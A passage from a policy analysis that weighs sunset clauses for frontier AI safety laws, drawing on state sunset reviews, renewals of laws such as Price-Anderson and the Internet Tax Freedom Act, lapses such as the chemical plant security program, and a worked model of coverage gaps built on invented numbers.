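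Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's argument compelling for taxes but think she applies it too broadly. Lawmakers have a special motive to put expiry dates in tax law, because they make a tax cut look cheaper. Underhill and Ayres (2022) report in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that official estimates put the cost of the 2017 tax law at $1.5 trillion over ten years, but that it would have cost $2.2 trillion without its expiry dates. Lawmakers would not have that motive for a duty to publish a safety framework, which has almost no effect on the federal budget.

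Expiry dates still give lawmakers an opportunity to raise money, and the problem may be worse in AI. The beneficiaries of a tax credit pay to keep it, but companies covered by an AI safety law could pay to weaken it or let it expire. Only a handful of very rich companies would have to agree on a position. They would have even more reason to spend if the same vote decided whether to keep a ban on state laws.

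### What state reviews changed

American states have tried expiry on a large scale. Colorado adopted one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and 35 states had passed such laws within a few years. A general sunset law schedules reviews for many agencies or programs, unlike a sunset clause in a single statute. In Texas, an agency first evaluates itself, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). Staff at a special commission then study its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. In Colorado, a state department reviews each expiring program and makes recommendations to the legislature, according to the Mercatus Center's *Colorado’s Expiring Benefit-Cost Analysis Requirements for Regulations*.

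Sunset reviews took a lot of time and money, and several states abandoned them. A table from the Mercatus Center lists 33 states with some kind of sunset review in 2010, but Florida repealed its sunset law the next year.

Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded in 1982 that the states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. Romano reads the record more favorably. No state closed a major agency, but some closed minor ones, and reviews improved how other agencies worked. Romano concedes that the research is limited and its favorable findings "mostly qualitative".

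A review can also shift power without improving the rules. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes it as a bargaining tool that gives legislators more influence over agencies that would otherwise answer mainly to the governor. Whether that influence leads to better rules depends on what the legislators want.

The largest estimate of the benefits comes from *An Iridescent Sunset*, by economists Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones (2026). They tested what they call the "Good Government Hypothesis", that regular reviews get rid of wasteful agencies and rules. They used data on American states from 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. They used two methods. Difference-in-differences compares how much states changed after adopting a sunset law with how much other states changed over the same period. Synthetic control compares each state that adopted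 a sunset law with a combination of several states that didn't.

In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports that states adopting sunset laws had, on average, about 27 percent higher economic output per person within ten years, or roughly $9,000. The gains tended to level off after about five years. Some groups of states showed small or negative effects, and the average shrank considerably when the researchers excluded states without a good match for comparison.

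The 27 percent figure is very hard to believe as the effect of sunset reviews alone. It would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years, which would more than double a typical American state's growth rate. Something else probably helped the states that adopted these laws. Oil is one possibility, since Texas, Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Wyoming all had sunset reviews, and oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s.

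Even a correct estimate would be weak evidence about frontier AI rules. Quandt and Jones measured economic output, so a state that dropped a useful safety rule and grew faster would count as a success. Most of the sunset laws they studied also applied to agencies, and only four states had them for the rules themselves. Among those four, the clearest gain was in Tennessee, at about $3,000 per person. Quandt suspects that early reviews removed a backlog of obvious waste, and that agencies then learned how to survive the reviews. A new AI law would not have such a backlog.

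Federal agencies have also reviewed rules that weren't set to expire. Frazier reports that these reviews led to very few changes in one period, while 90 percent of them led to changes in another. The 90 percent figure counts clarifications of wording as changes, so it doesn't measure how much the rules improved. Some changes were valuable, though. The Labor Department adopted the international standard for labeling hazardous chemicals, which should save manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years. Changes to hospital reporting rules should save $5 billion over the same period.

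*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, regularly review major rules. It also proposes a pilot study before the whole government adopts the idea. A pilot would at least produce better evidence than the states did.

Underhill and Ayres tested a different claim, that expiry dates make laws easier to pass. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. The proposal was liberal, conservative or neutral. It was permanent, had an ordinary expiry date, or would expire depending on the results of an evaluation.

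The expiry dates didn't raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative proposals, but didn't make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. They also made liberals more confident that a future Congress would change a conservative law that failed.

The volunteers weren't legislators, and neither topic was AI, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Congress would vote on a safety law. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that an end date will win over skeptics. If conservatives are the main skeptics of an AI bill, an end date might weaken the bill's protection without gaining many votes.

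### Four laws that came up for renewal

Individual renewals show more directly what legislators do when a deadline arrives.

| Law | First end date | Later end dates | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Tax Freedom Act | October 2001 | 2003, 2007, 2014, then several short extensions | Permanent since February 2016 |
| Ban on federal safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft | December 2012 | 2015, 2023, then several short extensions | Ends January 2028 |
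| Price-Anderson Act on nuclear accidents | August 1967 | 1977, 1987, 2002, 2003, 2025 | Ends December 2065 |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | May 2025 | None | Ends July 2027 |

Supporters of a freeze on state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from introducing taxes on internet access. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, replies that the act covered one well-defined activity, whereas the AI freeze the Senate rejected in 2025 would have covered everything from hiring to elections.

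The early renewals of the tax act changed its substance. The original definition of internet access left out telecommunications services, so some states taxed connections over telephone lines but not over cable. Congress mostly fixed this when it renewed the act in 2004. In 2007 it revised the definition and made clear that it included email. This is good evidence that a deadline can lead legislators to repair a technical definition, at least when well-organized groups on both sides, here the states and the internet companies, want the wording settled.

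Congress learned less from the later deadlines. In 2014 and 2015 it mostly postponed the expiry date, in spending bills that had little to do with internet taxes. It then made the freeze permanent, more than 17 years after passing it as a temporary measure. A three-year freeze on state AI laws could also be extended, which matters to people who accept it because it is short.

Advocates of light regulation praise the ban on safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft, which Congress passed in 2004 with a term of eight years. Congress expected companies to start flying passengers soon, which would give regulators flight data to work with. By the first deadline, no private company had taken a paying passenger to space on its own craft, and Congress extended the ban. In 2014 a Virgin Galactic spaceship broke up during a test flight, killing one of the pilots, and the next year Congress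 extended the ban again, to 2023.

The 2015 extension also encouraged the industry to develop voluntary standards and required an independent review of whether the industry was ready for safety rules. The research organization RAND carried out the review and recommended in 2023 that Congress let the ban expire, but Congress extended it to 2028. Congress had set a deadline and paid for independent advice, much as Romano recommends, but didn't follow that advice. It may have had good reasons, since few people had flown even by then, but this case doesn't support the idea that legislators base renewals on evidence.

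The Price-Anderson Act is the best example of lawmakers learning from an expiring law. Congress passed it in 1957 because power companies wouldn't build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The act capped their liability. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million of damage, and the government would pay up to $500 million more.

Later renewals moved much of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. In 1975 Congress required every reactor owner to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after a serious accident anywhere in the country. In 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, it raised the maximum to $63 million, and in 2005 to about $96 million.

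Two features of the act help explain this record. New reactors couldn't get the act's protection after the end date, so the nuclear industry needed the renewals and Congress could ask for something in return. Regulators also had to report to Congress about four years before the 1987 and 2002 deadlines, which left plenty of time to study the results. Companies would have no such reason to want the renewal of an AI safety law that contained only duties, and a term of 18 months or three years would be too short for a report four years ahead.

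Price-Anderson also suggests that lawmakers can stop learning even when a law has an expiry date. When Congress renewed the act in 2024, it raised a limit on liability for accidents abroad but left the main system unchanged. It set the next deadline 41 years away, when few of the legislators who voted for the renewal will still be in Congress.

Utah's AI Policy Act is the closest case to frontier AI, though it is much milder than California's law. It created a state office for AI policy and a program that lets companies test products while the state relaxes some of its rules. The act took effect in May 2024 and was due to end a year later. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the end date to July 1, 2027, and changed nothing else in the act.

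Legislators had less than a year of experience to go on, so a simple extension was sensible. They also nearly missed their own deadline. The bill would normally have taken effect on May 7, six days after the act was due to end. It could start sooner only if two-thirds of the members of each house voted for it.

In 2025, Utah passed a separate bill that narrowed the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, so that it applied mainly when a customer clearly asked or when the conversation was high-risk. Legislators were able to act on what they had learned in a year, but they didn't use the renewal to do it.

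### Two rewrites without an expiry date

Colorado's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no expiry date. It covers AI systems that help make "consequential" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers would have had to document their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe it in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* as the only state law of its kind at the time. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had cut its version to a few narrow rules.

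Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it. He called a special session in August 2025 to amend it, but legislators couldn't agree on revisions and settled for the delay to June 2026. They rewrote the act in 2026.

The European Union changed its AI Act at about the same time. Duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The European Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and they became law in July 2026. They delayed the duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

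Both cases count against the premise that legislatures rarely repair a law without an expiry date. But Colorado and the EU did face a deadline, because companies would soon have had to comply with rules that even some supporters of the rules thought unready. A start date can therefore force a decision much as an expiry date does, except that the law takes effect if legislators fail to agree.

A start date can prompt legislators to review a law only once, however. The EU's duties for general-purpose models were already in force, and the Digital Omnibus left them largely alone. That could mean they were working well enough, or that European legislators had less reason to look at them because companies were already complying. SB 53 is now in the same position, since it too is in force.

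The pressure in both places also came mostly from people who wanted lighter or later duties. Colorado and the EU therefore show that legislators can relax a lasting law when companies push for it, but they are weaker evidence that legislators would strengthen one. The EU did add one new ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It followed a public outcry in early 2026 over images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Parliament and the Council were already considering an AI bill because the start date was approaching, so they could add the ban to it.

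## What happened when protective laws lapsed

Utah's legislators nearly missed the deadline for renewing their AI act. In July 2023, Congress let a program that protected chemical plants from terrorists expire, although the House had just voted 409 to 1 to renew it. More than three years later, Congress still hasn't restored it.

Anyone who wants frontier AI rules to expire must assume that legislators will renew a useful law in time, or that little harm will follow if they don't. Congress has kept its nuclear liability and spaceflight laws going for decades, but it has let other protective laws lapse, including some with very broad support.

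### The chemical plant program

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). A facility had to report to the government if it held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals. Officials then decided which facilities were high-risk, and by 2023 they had chosen about 3,200 out of 45,000, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

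Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering areas such as fences, site access and cybersecurity. Inspectors visited about every two years and could order a company to fix problems. The government also had to check anyone with access to the most sensitive areas against its terrorist watchlist. Companies can't do this themselves because they can't see the list.

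The chemical industry wanted to keep the program. One trade association urged senators to "expeditiously pass" the House bill, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Renewal had Senate sponsors from both parties. Congress had renewed the program many times, at first mostly a year at a time in spending bills.

The House voted only two days before the deadline. To pass the bill that quickly, the Senate needed unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He questioned whether the program duplicated other government work and wanted to attach a separate bill about duplication. Senate leaders could have overcome his objection with a series of votes, but that can take days. They were trying to finish the annual defense bill before the August break, so the program ended.

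On July 28, CISA told the facilities that they no longer had to comply. The agency had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* reported that more than a third of inspections found a security gap. At those rates, inspectors would have carried out about 6,400 more inspections by early December 2026 and found security gaps in more than 2,000 of them.

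The watchlist checks stopped too. CISA had been vetting about 9,000 names a month, so four months after the lapse, companies had made access decisions about some 36,000 unchecked people. By now the figure would be about 360,000. In almost eight years the checks had identified 13 people on the watchlist, though being on it doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. That rate suggests the checks would have found five or six more since the lapse.

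The government also stopped learning which new facilities had dangerous chemicals, because they no longer had to report them. CISA estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired such chemicals in the first four months, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*.

Nobody has measured how much the lapse raised the risk of an attack. CISA told GAO that it hadn't assessed the effects. GAO tried to study the old inspection records, but CISA no longer kept them in a usable form. Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that a few years without one would be weak evidence. Legislators deciding whether to revive the program would therefore have less evidence now than in 2023.

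Some companies kept up their precautions. A security director at Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, told Quartz that a company of its size could and would continue with its existing plans, but worried that firms under financial pressure might not. Similarly, a rich AI developer can easily keep publishing its safety framework after the law ends, but one that is running out of money might stop.

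At first the government kept most of its chemical security experts. The roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs and moved to a voluntary program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. In September 2024, more than a year after the lapse, 214 people at CISA still worked on chemical security. A year later there were 52, because the Trump administration had cut the agency's workforce. The voluntary program then stopped doing most of its on-site assessments.

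Watchlist checks were hard to restart without the old law, even though they were cheap and the industry had asked for them. In its September 2026 report, GAO recommended that CISA offer the checks to companies that wanted them. The old checks had cost about $500,000 a year, and the companies GAO interviewed considered their loss the most serious result of the lapse. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

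### Why money can't keep a duty alive

Congress very often misses renewal deadlines, but the programs usually continue. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began, up from 1,264 in the office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*. These provisions guide Congress on how much to spend on a program, often for a limited number of years. Congress still provided $494 billion in 2026 for programs linked to 512 of the expired authorizations. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire during the year.

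Most programs with expired authorizations can continue because the laws that created them have no end date, and only the guidance on funding has expired. Rules in both houses discourage spending on such programs, but legislators often waive those rules.

Funding alone can't keep a legal duty on a private company in force. An agency with money can pay its inspectors, but they can't enter a factory against the owner's wishes unless a current law allows it. After CFATS lapsed in July 2023, the chemical inspectors still had their salaries but no power to inspect. Congress can extend a duty through a spending bill, as it used to do for CFATS, but it is then passing a new law as well as supplying money.

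The same would be true of AI. If Illinois's audit requirement expired, the state could keep paying the officials who read the audits, but no company would have to send them one. A government office that tests models could do better if the law that created it were still in force, because companies might still volunteer their models. The budget office's count therefore makes lapses look less harmful than they would be for duties on frontier AI companies.

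### The information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another. The Great American AI Act would have extended it until 2035. The 2015 law's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, as government funding ran out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). Congress revived it 43 days later in the bill that ended the shutdown.

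That extension ended on January 30, 2026, and the act lapsed for four more days until Congress renewed it on February 3 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). In September, another short-term funding bill moved the expiration date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

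Paul was again the main obstacle, this time as chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he would support a long renewal only if it stopped officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a condition that has little to do with sharing data about cyberattacks. A House committee had voted unanimously for a ten-year renewal. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress for the same thing in November 2026, and that senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also wanted a simple extension. The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defense bill, but the Senate left the extension out of its version.

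The lapses seem to have done little damage. MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn* reported that Halcyon, an anti-ransomware company, kept sharing information as though the act were still in force. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) noted that other companies had to reconsider the legal risk. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share this kind of information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in the past year, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged some organizations from starting to share. These are impressions, since nobody seems to have published a count of what companies held back.

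Congress also repaired this lapse by making the February renewal retroactive to September 30, 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That protected companies that had kept sharing information during the lapse from lawsuits over what they shared. A lapsed duty is much harder to repair, because Congress can't retroactively inspect a factory or test an AI model before a release that has already happened.

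The information-sharing act is also a disappointing example for people who think deadlines improve laws. Daniel told Roll Call that the act needs new definitions to deal with AI, such as one for attacks that copy a model by collecting its answers. Congress could have added them when the act came up for renewal, but after more than a year of short extensions it hadn't done so. Daniel thought the fight over renewal had also distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. He now wants a medium-term renewal of the old text to give legislators time to write a better one.

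Paul will lose the chair in January because Democrats won the Senate in November 2026. That may help, but he wasn't a chairman when he blocked the chemical program, and any senator can object to unanimous consent.

### The Patriot Act powers

Three surveillance powers expired on March 15, 2020. One let investigators obtain business records for terrorism and espionage cases, and another let a wiretap follow a suspect who kept changing phones. The third allowed surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism who had no known link to a foreign group. The government had called these powers critical for years, but their expiry was overlooked in the rush to pass coronavirus legislation, according to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020).

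The House had passed a renewal with some reforms four days before the deadline. Senate leaders knew they lacked the votes to take up the House bill without debating amendments, so the Senate passed a plain 77-day extension the day after the powers expired. By then the House had left town without voting on it, as EFF, a digital rights group, explained at the time. In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill by 80 votes to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*. President Trump then threatened a veto and House leaders called off their vote, so the two houses never passed the same renewal. The powers have been gone for more than six and a half years.

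After March 15, investigators could still use the expired powers in investigations that had already begun, as *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions That Expired on March 15, 2020*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains. In new cases, the records power went back to a narrower version from before 2001, which covered businesses such as hotels and car rental companies. Investigators also still had ordinary warrants and subpoenas.

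There seems to be no public estimate of how many investigations suffered. Congress has managed for so long without the powers that this is some evidence officials had exaggerated how much they needed them. Expiry can be a useful way to test a law by removing it. This is reasonable when older powers remain available, but dangerous when the law is the only protection against a rare disaster.

The same powers had also lapsed for about a day in 2015, after Paul blocked a short extension. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed them and put new limits on government surveillance. A brief lapse followed by a revised law is much closer to what advocates of expiry hope for.

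### The assault weapons ban

The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 is the closest match to the design some people want for AI, because it was both precise and temporary. It stopped companies from making or selling certain new semiautomatic guns for ten years. The ban covered a list of named models and any gun with at least two features from another list. For a rifle that took detachable magazines, these features included a bayonet mount and a folding stock. The law also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. People could keep the guns and magazines they already had.

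After the 1994 federal assault weapons ban took effect, gun makers soon removed a feature or two from their rifles and sold almost the same guns legally. Congress didn't fix the ban's definition of an assault weapon in the ten years it was in force, and let the ban expire on September 13, 2004.

The federal assault weapons ban lapsed mostly because of opposition to it. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal of the ban to a bill that would have protected the gun industry from lawsuits. The industry's supporters then turned against their own bill, and the Senate rejected it. House leaders never held a vote on renewing the ban. In 2022 the House narrowly passed a new ban, but the Senate did not pass it.

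Researchers still disagree about what the ban achieved. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who led an evaluation for the Justice Department in 2004, concluded that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure reliably. Criminals had used the banned guns in only a small share of gun crimes, and millions of older large magazines were still in circulation. Some later studies found fewer deaths in mass shootings while the ban was in force, but mass shootings are rare enough that other changes could explain the difference.

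The lapse has made a new ban harder to write. Americans now own more than 20 million rifles of this kind, and a law that again exempted existing guns would leave them all in circulation. A lapse in AI rules could cause a worse version of this problem. If a developer published a dangerous model's weights during the lapse, people could copy them without limit, and no later law could recall them.

### When a law has lost its support

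One could reply that some laws lapse because legislators no longer want them. In those cases, the expiry date worked as intended, and calling the lapse a failure assumes that the law was worth keeping.

| Law | Time without it, as of early December 2026 | What stood in the way | Support for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant program | 3 years and 4 months | One senator's objection and a crowded calendar | House voted 409 to 1 |
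| Information-sharing act | 43 days, then 4 days | One committee chairman and a government shutdown | House committee was unanimous |
| Patriot Act powers | 6 years and 8 months | Disagreement over reforms, the pandemic and a veto threat | Each house passed its own version |
| Assault weapons ban | 22 years | Opposition, especially in the House | Senate voted 52 to 47 |

The reply fits the assault weapons ban fairly well and the Patriot Act powers in part. It doesn't fit the chemical program or the information-sharing act, which would almost certainly have passed if the Senate had voted on them.

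Even the assault weapons ban had a narrow majority in the Senate in 2004. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed both houses to repeal it and would probably have failed. Because it had an expiry date, opposition in one house was enough to end it. People who think a law should bind companies only while both houses still want it will approve of that result.

Four cases are a small sample, and one senator played a large part in two of them, but in each case Congress either ended the lapse within weeks or never ended it. The information-sharing act came back because its supporters could put it in funding bills that Congress needed to pass. The other three laws had no such help after they expired. Supporters also find it harder to persuade busy colleagues that renewal is urgent once a law has lapsed without disaster.

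### What to expect for frontier AI

A short lapse in a frontier AI law would probably do little harm, because it would free only a few large developers from their duties and officials could easily contact all of them. Most would probably keep their safety frameworks through a lapse of a few weeks, much as Brenntag kept its security plans. However, if one of 3,200 chemical plants drops its precautions, the danger is mostly to people who live nearby, but if one of five AI developers stopped testing its models for help with biological weapons, people everywhere could be at risk.

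A new developer would be harder to deal with. Like the 200 chemical facilities, a company that trained its first frontier model during a lapse would have no duty to tell anyone it had done so.

Public interest in AI would make a safety law easier to renew in some ways. Few voters had heard of the chemical program, whereas newspapers would report that the country's main AI safety law was about to expire, and Senate leaders would find it harder to say they had no time for a vote. But senators can also use an important renewal to demand something else. Paul wanted a speech provision in return for renewing a cybersecurity law, and senators could similarly hold up an AI bill over copyright, children's chatbots or the power of the states.

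It is more worrying that both laws lapsed even though industry supported them. Chemical companies asked Congress to renew their own regulation because they valued the watchlist checks, and businesses wanted the information-sharing act because it protected them from lawsuits. AI companies that wanted their duties to end wouldn't need to persuade a majority if they could find one senator willing to object shortly before the deadline. Adding a ban on state laws might win the companies' support for renewal, but strong business support wasn't enough to get the information-sharing act renewed before it expired.

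The risk also builds up with each renewal. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a law has a 10 percent chance of ending for good each time it comes up for renewal. If it expires every three years, it comes up four times in its first 12 years, and the chance of losing it in that period is about 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). If it expires every six years, it comes up only twice, and the chance falls to 19 percent. Short terms would help keep a precise definition up to date, but they also make the law more likely to end by accident.

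All four cases come from Congress, where the Senate's rules give one member unusual power to delay a bill. A lone legislator in California can't block a bill this way, although a committee chair often can. An expiry date would therefore probably be less dangerous in a state law like SB 53 than in a federal one.

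## The gap in coverage when a new kind of AI arrives

A renewal date might shorten the time that a new kind of AI stays outside a law's definitions. Whether that is worth the risk that the law lapses depends on how long that gap would last with and without the date.

### From a new method to a new duty

A coverage gap opens and closes in five steps.

1. A developer finds a new way to build capable systems, and the legal definition doesn't cover them.
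2. The developer starts to use or sell the systems without owing any reports on them.
3. Officials find out about the systems and realize that the law misses them.
4. Legislators agree on new wording.
5. The new duties take effect, after a delay for companies and regulators to prepare.

Officials may be slow to notice a new kind of AI because they often depend on people volunteering information. The public learned only from a co-founder that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had stayed below the compute threshold. In June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials reportedly acted against Anthropic's newest models after another American company told them that researchers had found a way around the safety guardrails. Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise, yet Anthropic had announced its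 Mythos model's hacking abilities two months earlier, and newspapers had covered them widely. An obscure company with an unfamiliar method would attract much less attention.

Legislators then need time to agree. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed on December 2 (Targeted News Service). By then there were two other serious bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Eight months after the Mythos announcement, Congress had passed none of them.

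Europe already had an AI bill in progress when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the bill's duties for general-purpose models took effect only two years and eight months later.

The delay between passing a law and enforcing it varies a great deal.

| Law or bill | Time from enactment to the main duties |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 3 months |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 90 days for government tests |
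| New York RAISE Act | 12 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 12 months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 12 months for safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 months, or 18 for frameworks and audits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | 18 months for most measures |

The 90-day figure comes from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current federal bills but call the 18-month wait its biggest problem. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, most of its measures would start on January 1, 2029. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the computation needed to reach a given capability level would fall about 15-fold over those 18 months.

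Some of the wait is hard to avoid. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that don't exist yet. The SAFE AI Act would go further and put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them. Those evaluators would need tests too, and a new kind of AI would make the shortage of tests worse. People have spent years learning how to probe a chatbot with written questions, and much of what they've learned would be useless for a system that learned by moving a robot around a warehouse.

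Extending a law that already works should be quicker than starting one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their first frameworks, but a company that qualified later would have only 90 days. By then the agency would exist, and the company could copy other companies' frameworks.

As a rough guess, officials might take six months to a year to notice a gap, legislators one to two years to act, and the new duties three to 18 months to take effect. The gap would then last between 21 months and four and a half years.

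### What might replace today's models

Several lines of research could produce a new kind of AI. World models learn largely from video and other sensory data to predict how their surroundings will change. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to build them at the startup AMI Labs. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mostly by trial and error instead of from human writing. Models that keep learning after release were still mainly a research goal in 2026. The startup Inception was already selling diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and then refine it. Their main appeal was speed. Nvidia and IBM had released models that usually combined the standard design with state-space layers, which need less computation to handle long texts. None of these approaches had displaced large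 pretrained models at the frontier by December 2026.

Diffusion and state-space models would probably not create a gap in coverage by themselves. The state laws and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act don't mention a model's internal design, so either kind would count as a frontier model if it took enough computation to train.

It is less clear whether these laws would cover a system that learned entirely by trial and error. All of them require a foundation model to be "trained on a broad data set", and a system that generated its own experience might not have used a data set at all. A world model that only steered robots might not meet the separate requirement of "generality of output". A model that never stopped learning could pass 10^26 operations after release, without its developer having decided to train a frontier model. Lawyers could argue for coverage in each case, but the developer would have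 a respectable argument against it.

A gap in coverage can open without a new paradigm, as Anthropic's smaller models show. But a gap caused by a new paradigm is harder to close, because changing a number in the rules won't be enough.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a narrow AI law expires every three years. In its first nine years, legislators have to renew it twice, in year three and year six. If they have a 20 percent chance of missing each deadline, and the law lapses for a year whenever they do, the expected time without a law is 0.4 years (2 × 0.2 × 1).

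Let p be the chance that a new paradigm arrives during those nine years and falls outside the definition. If the narrow law were permanent, legislators would take four years to fix it, so the expected gap in coverage would be 4p years.

The expiring law comes up for a vote every three years. If a new paradigm is equally likely to arrive at any point in that term, the average wait for the next vote is 1.5 years. Suppose each vote has an 80 percent chance of updating the definition. Each failed vote adds three years to the gap, and the average number of failures before a success is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The expected gap is 1.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.25 years, which is 1.75 years shorter than under the permanent law.

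Adding the lapses gives 0.4 + 2.25p years for the expiring law. The expiring law does better than the permanent narrow law if 1.75p is greater than 0.4, or p is above about 23 percent.

A permanent technology-neutral law does better than both. If it has an even chance of covering the new systems, and takes four years to fix when it doesn't, its expected gap is 2p years, which is less than 0.4 + 2.25p for any value of p.

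| Law | Expected years uncovered | If p is 10% | If p is 30% | If p is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent and narrow | 4p | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Three-year and narrow | 0.4 + 2.25p | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| Permanent and neutral | 2p | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

All of these inputs are invented, and some of them strongly affect the comparison between the two narrow laws. The next table changes one input at a time.

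| Change to the example | Chance of a new paradigm above which the expiring law beats the permanent narrow one |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Each renewal has a 10% chance of a lapse | 11% |
| Lapses last two years | 46% |
| Legislators take six years to fix the permanent law | 11% |
| Legislators take three years to fix the permanent law | 53% |
| Each renewal has a 50% chance of updating the definition | Never |
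| Updated duties start 90 days after the renewal vote | 27% |
| Updated duties start 18 months after the renewal vote | Never |

The 80 percent chance of an update looks optimistic. Congress fixed a definition in two early renewals of the Internet Tax Freedom Act, but the later renewals mostly just moved the expiry date, as did those of Utah's AI act and the information-sharing act. If the chance of an update is below about 55 percent, the average gap under the expiring law is longer than four years, and the expiry date does harm even if a new paradigm is certain to arrive.

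The start date matters almost as much. The permanent law's four-year gap includes the time companies get to prepare, but the expiring law's 2.25-year gap ends on the day of the vote. If the updated duties started 18 months later, as most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would, the expiring law's average gap would grow to 3.75 years, only three months shorter than the permanent law's. That isn't enough to make up for the lapses, so anyone who wants a law to expire should also want the renewed version to start quickly.

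The neutral law's advantage is more robust, but it also depends on a guess that the law has an even chance of usefully covering the new systems. That guess may be optimistic, because in New Mexico and China broad definitions covered chatbots before the duties suited them. If the chance were only one in four, the neutral law's expected gap would be 3p years, and the expiring narrow law would have the shorter expected gap once p exceeded 53 percent.

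A legislature could also make a neutral law expire. With the same numbers, this would leave 0.4 + 1.125p years uncovered, fewer than under the permanent neutral law if p is above 46 percent. So someone who was fairly sure a new paradigm was coming, and trusted legislators to use their votes well, would have reason to want a neutral law that expires.

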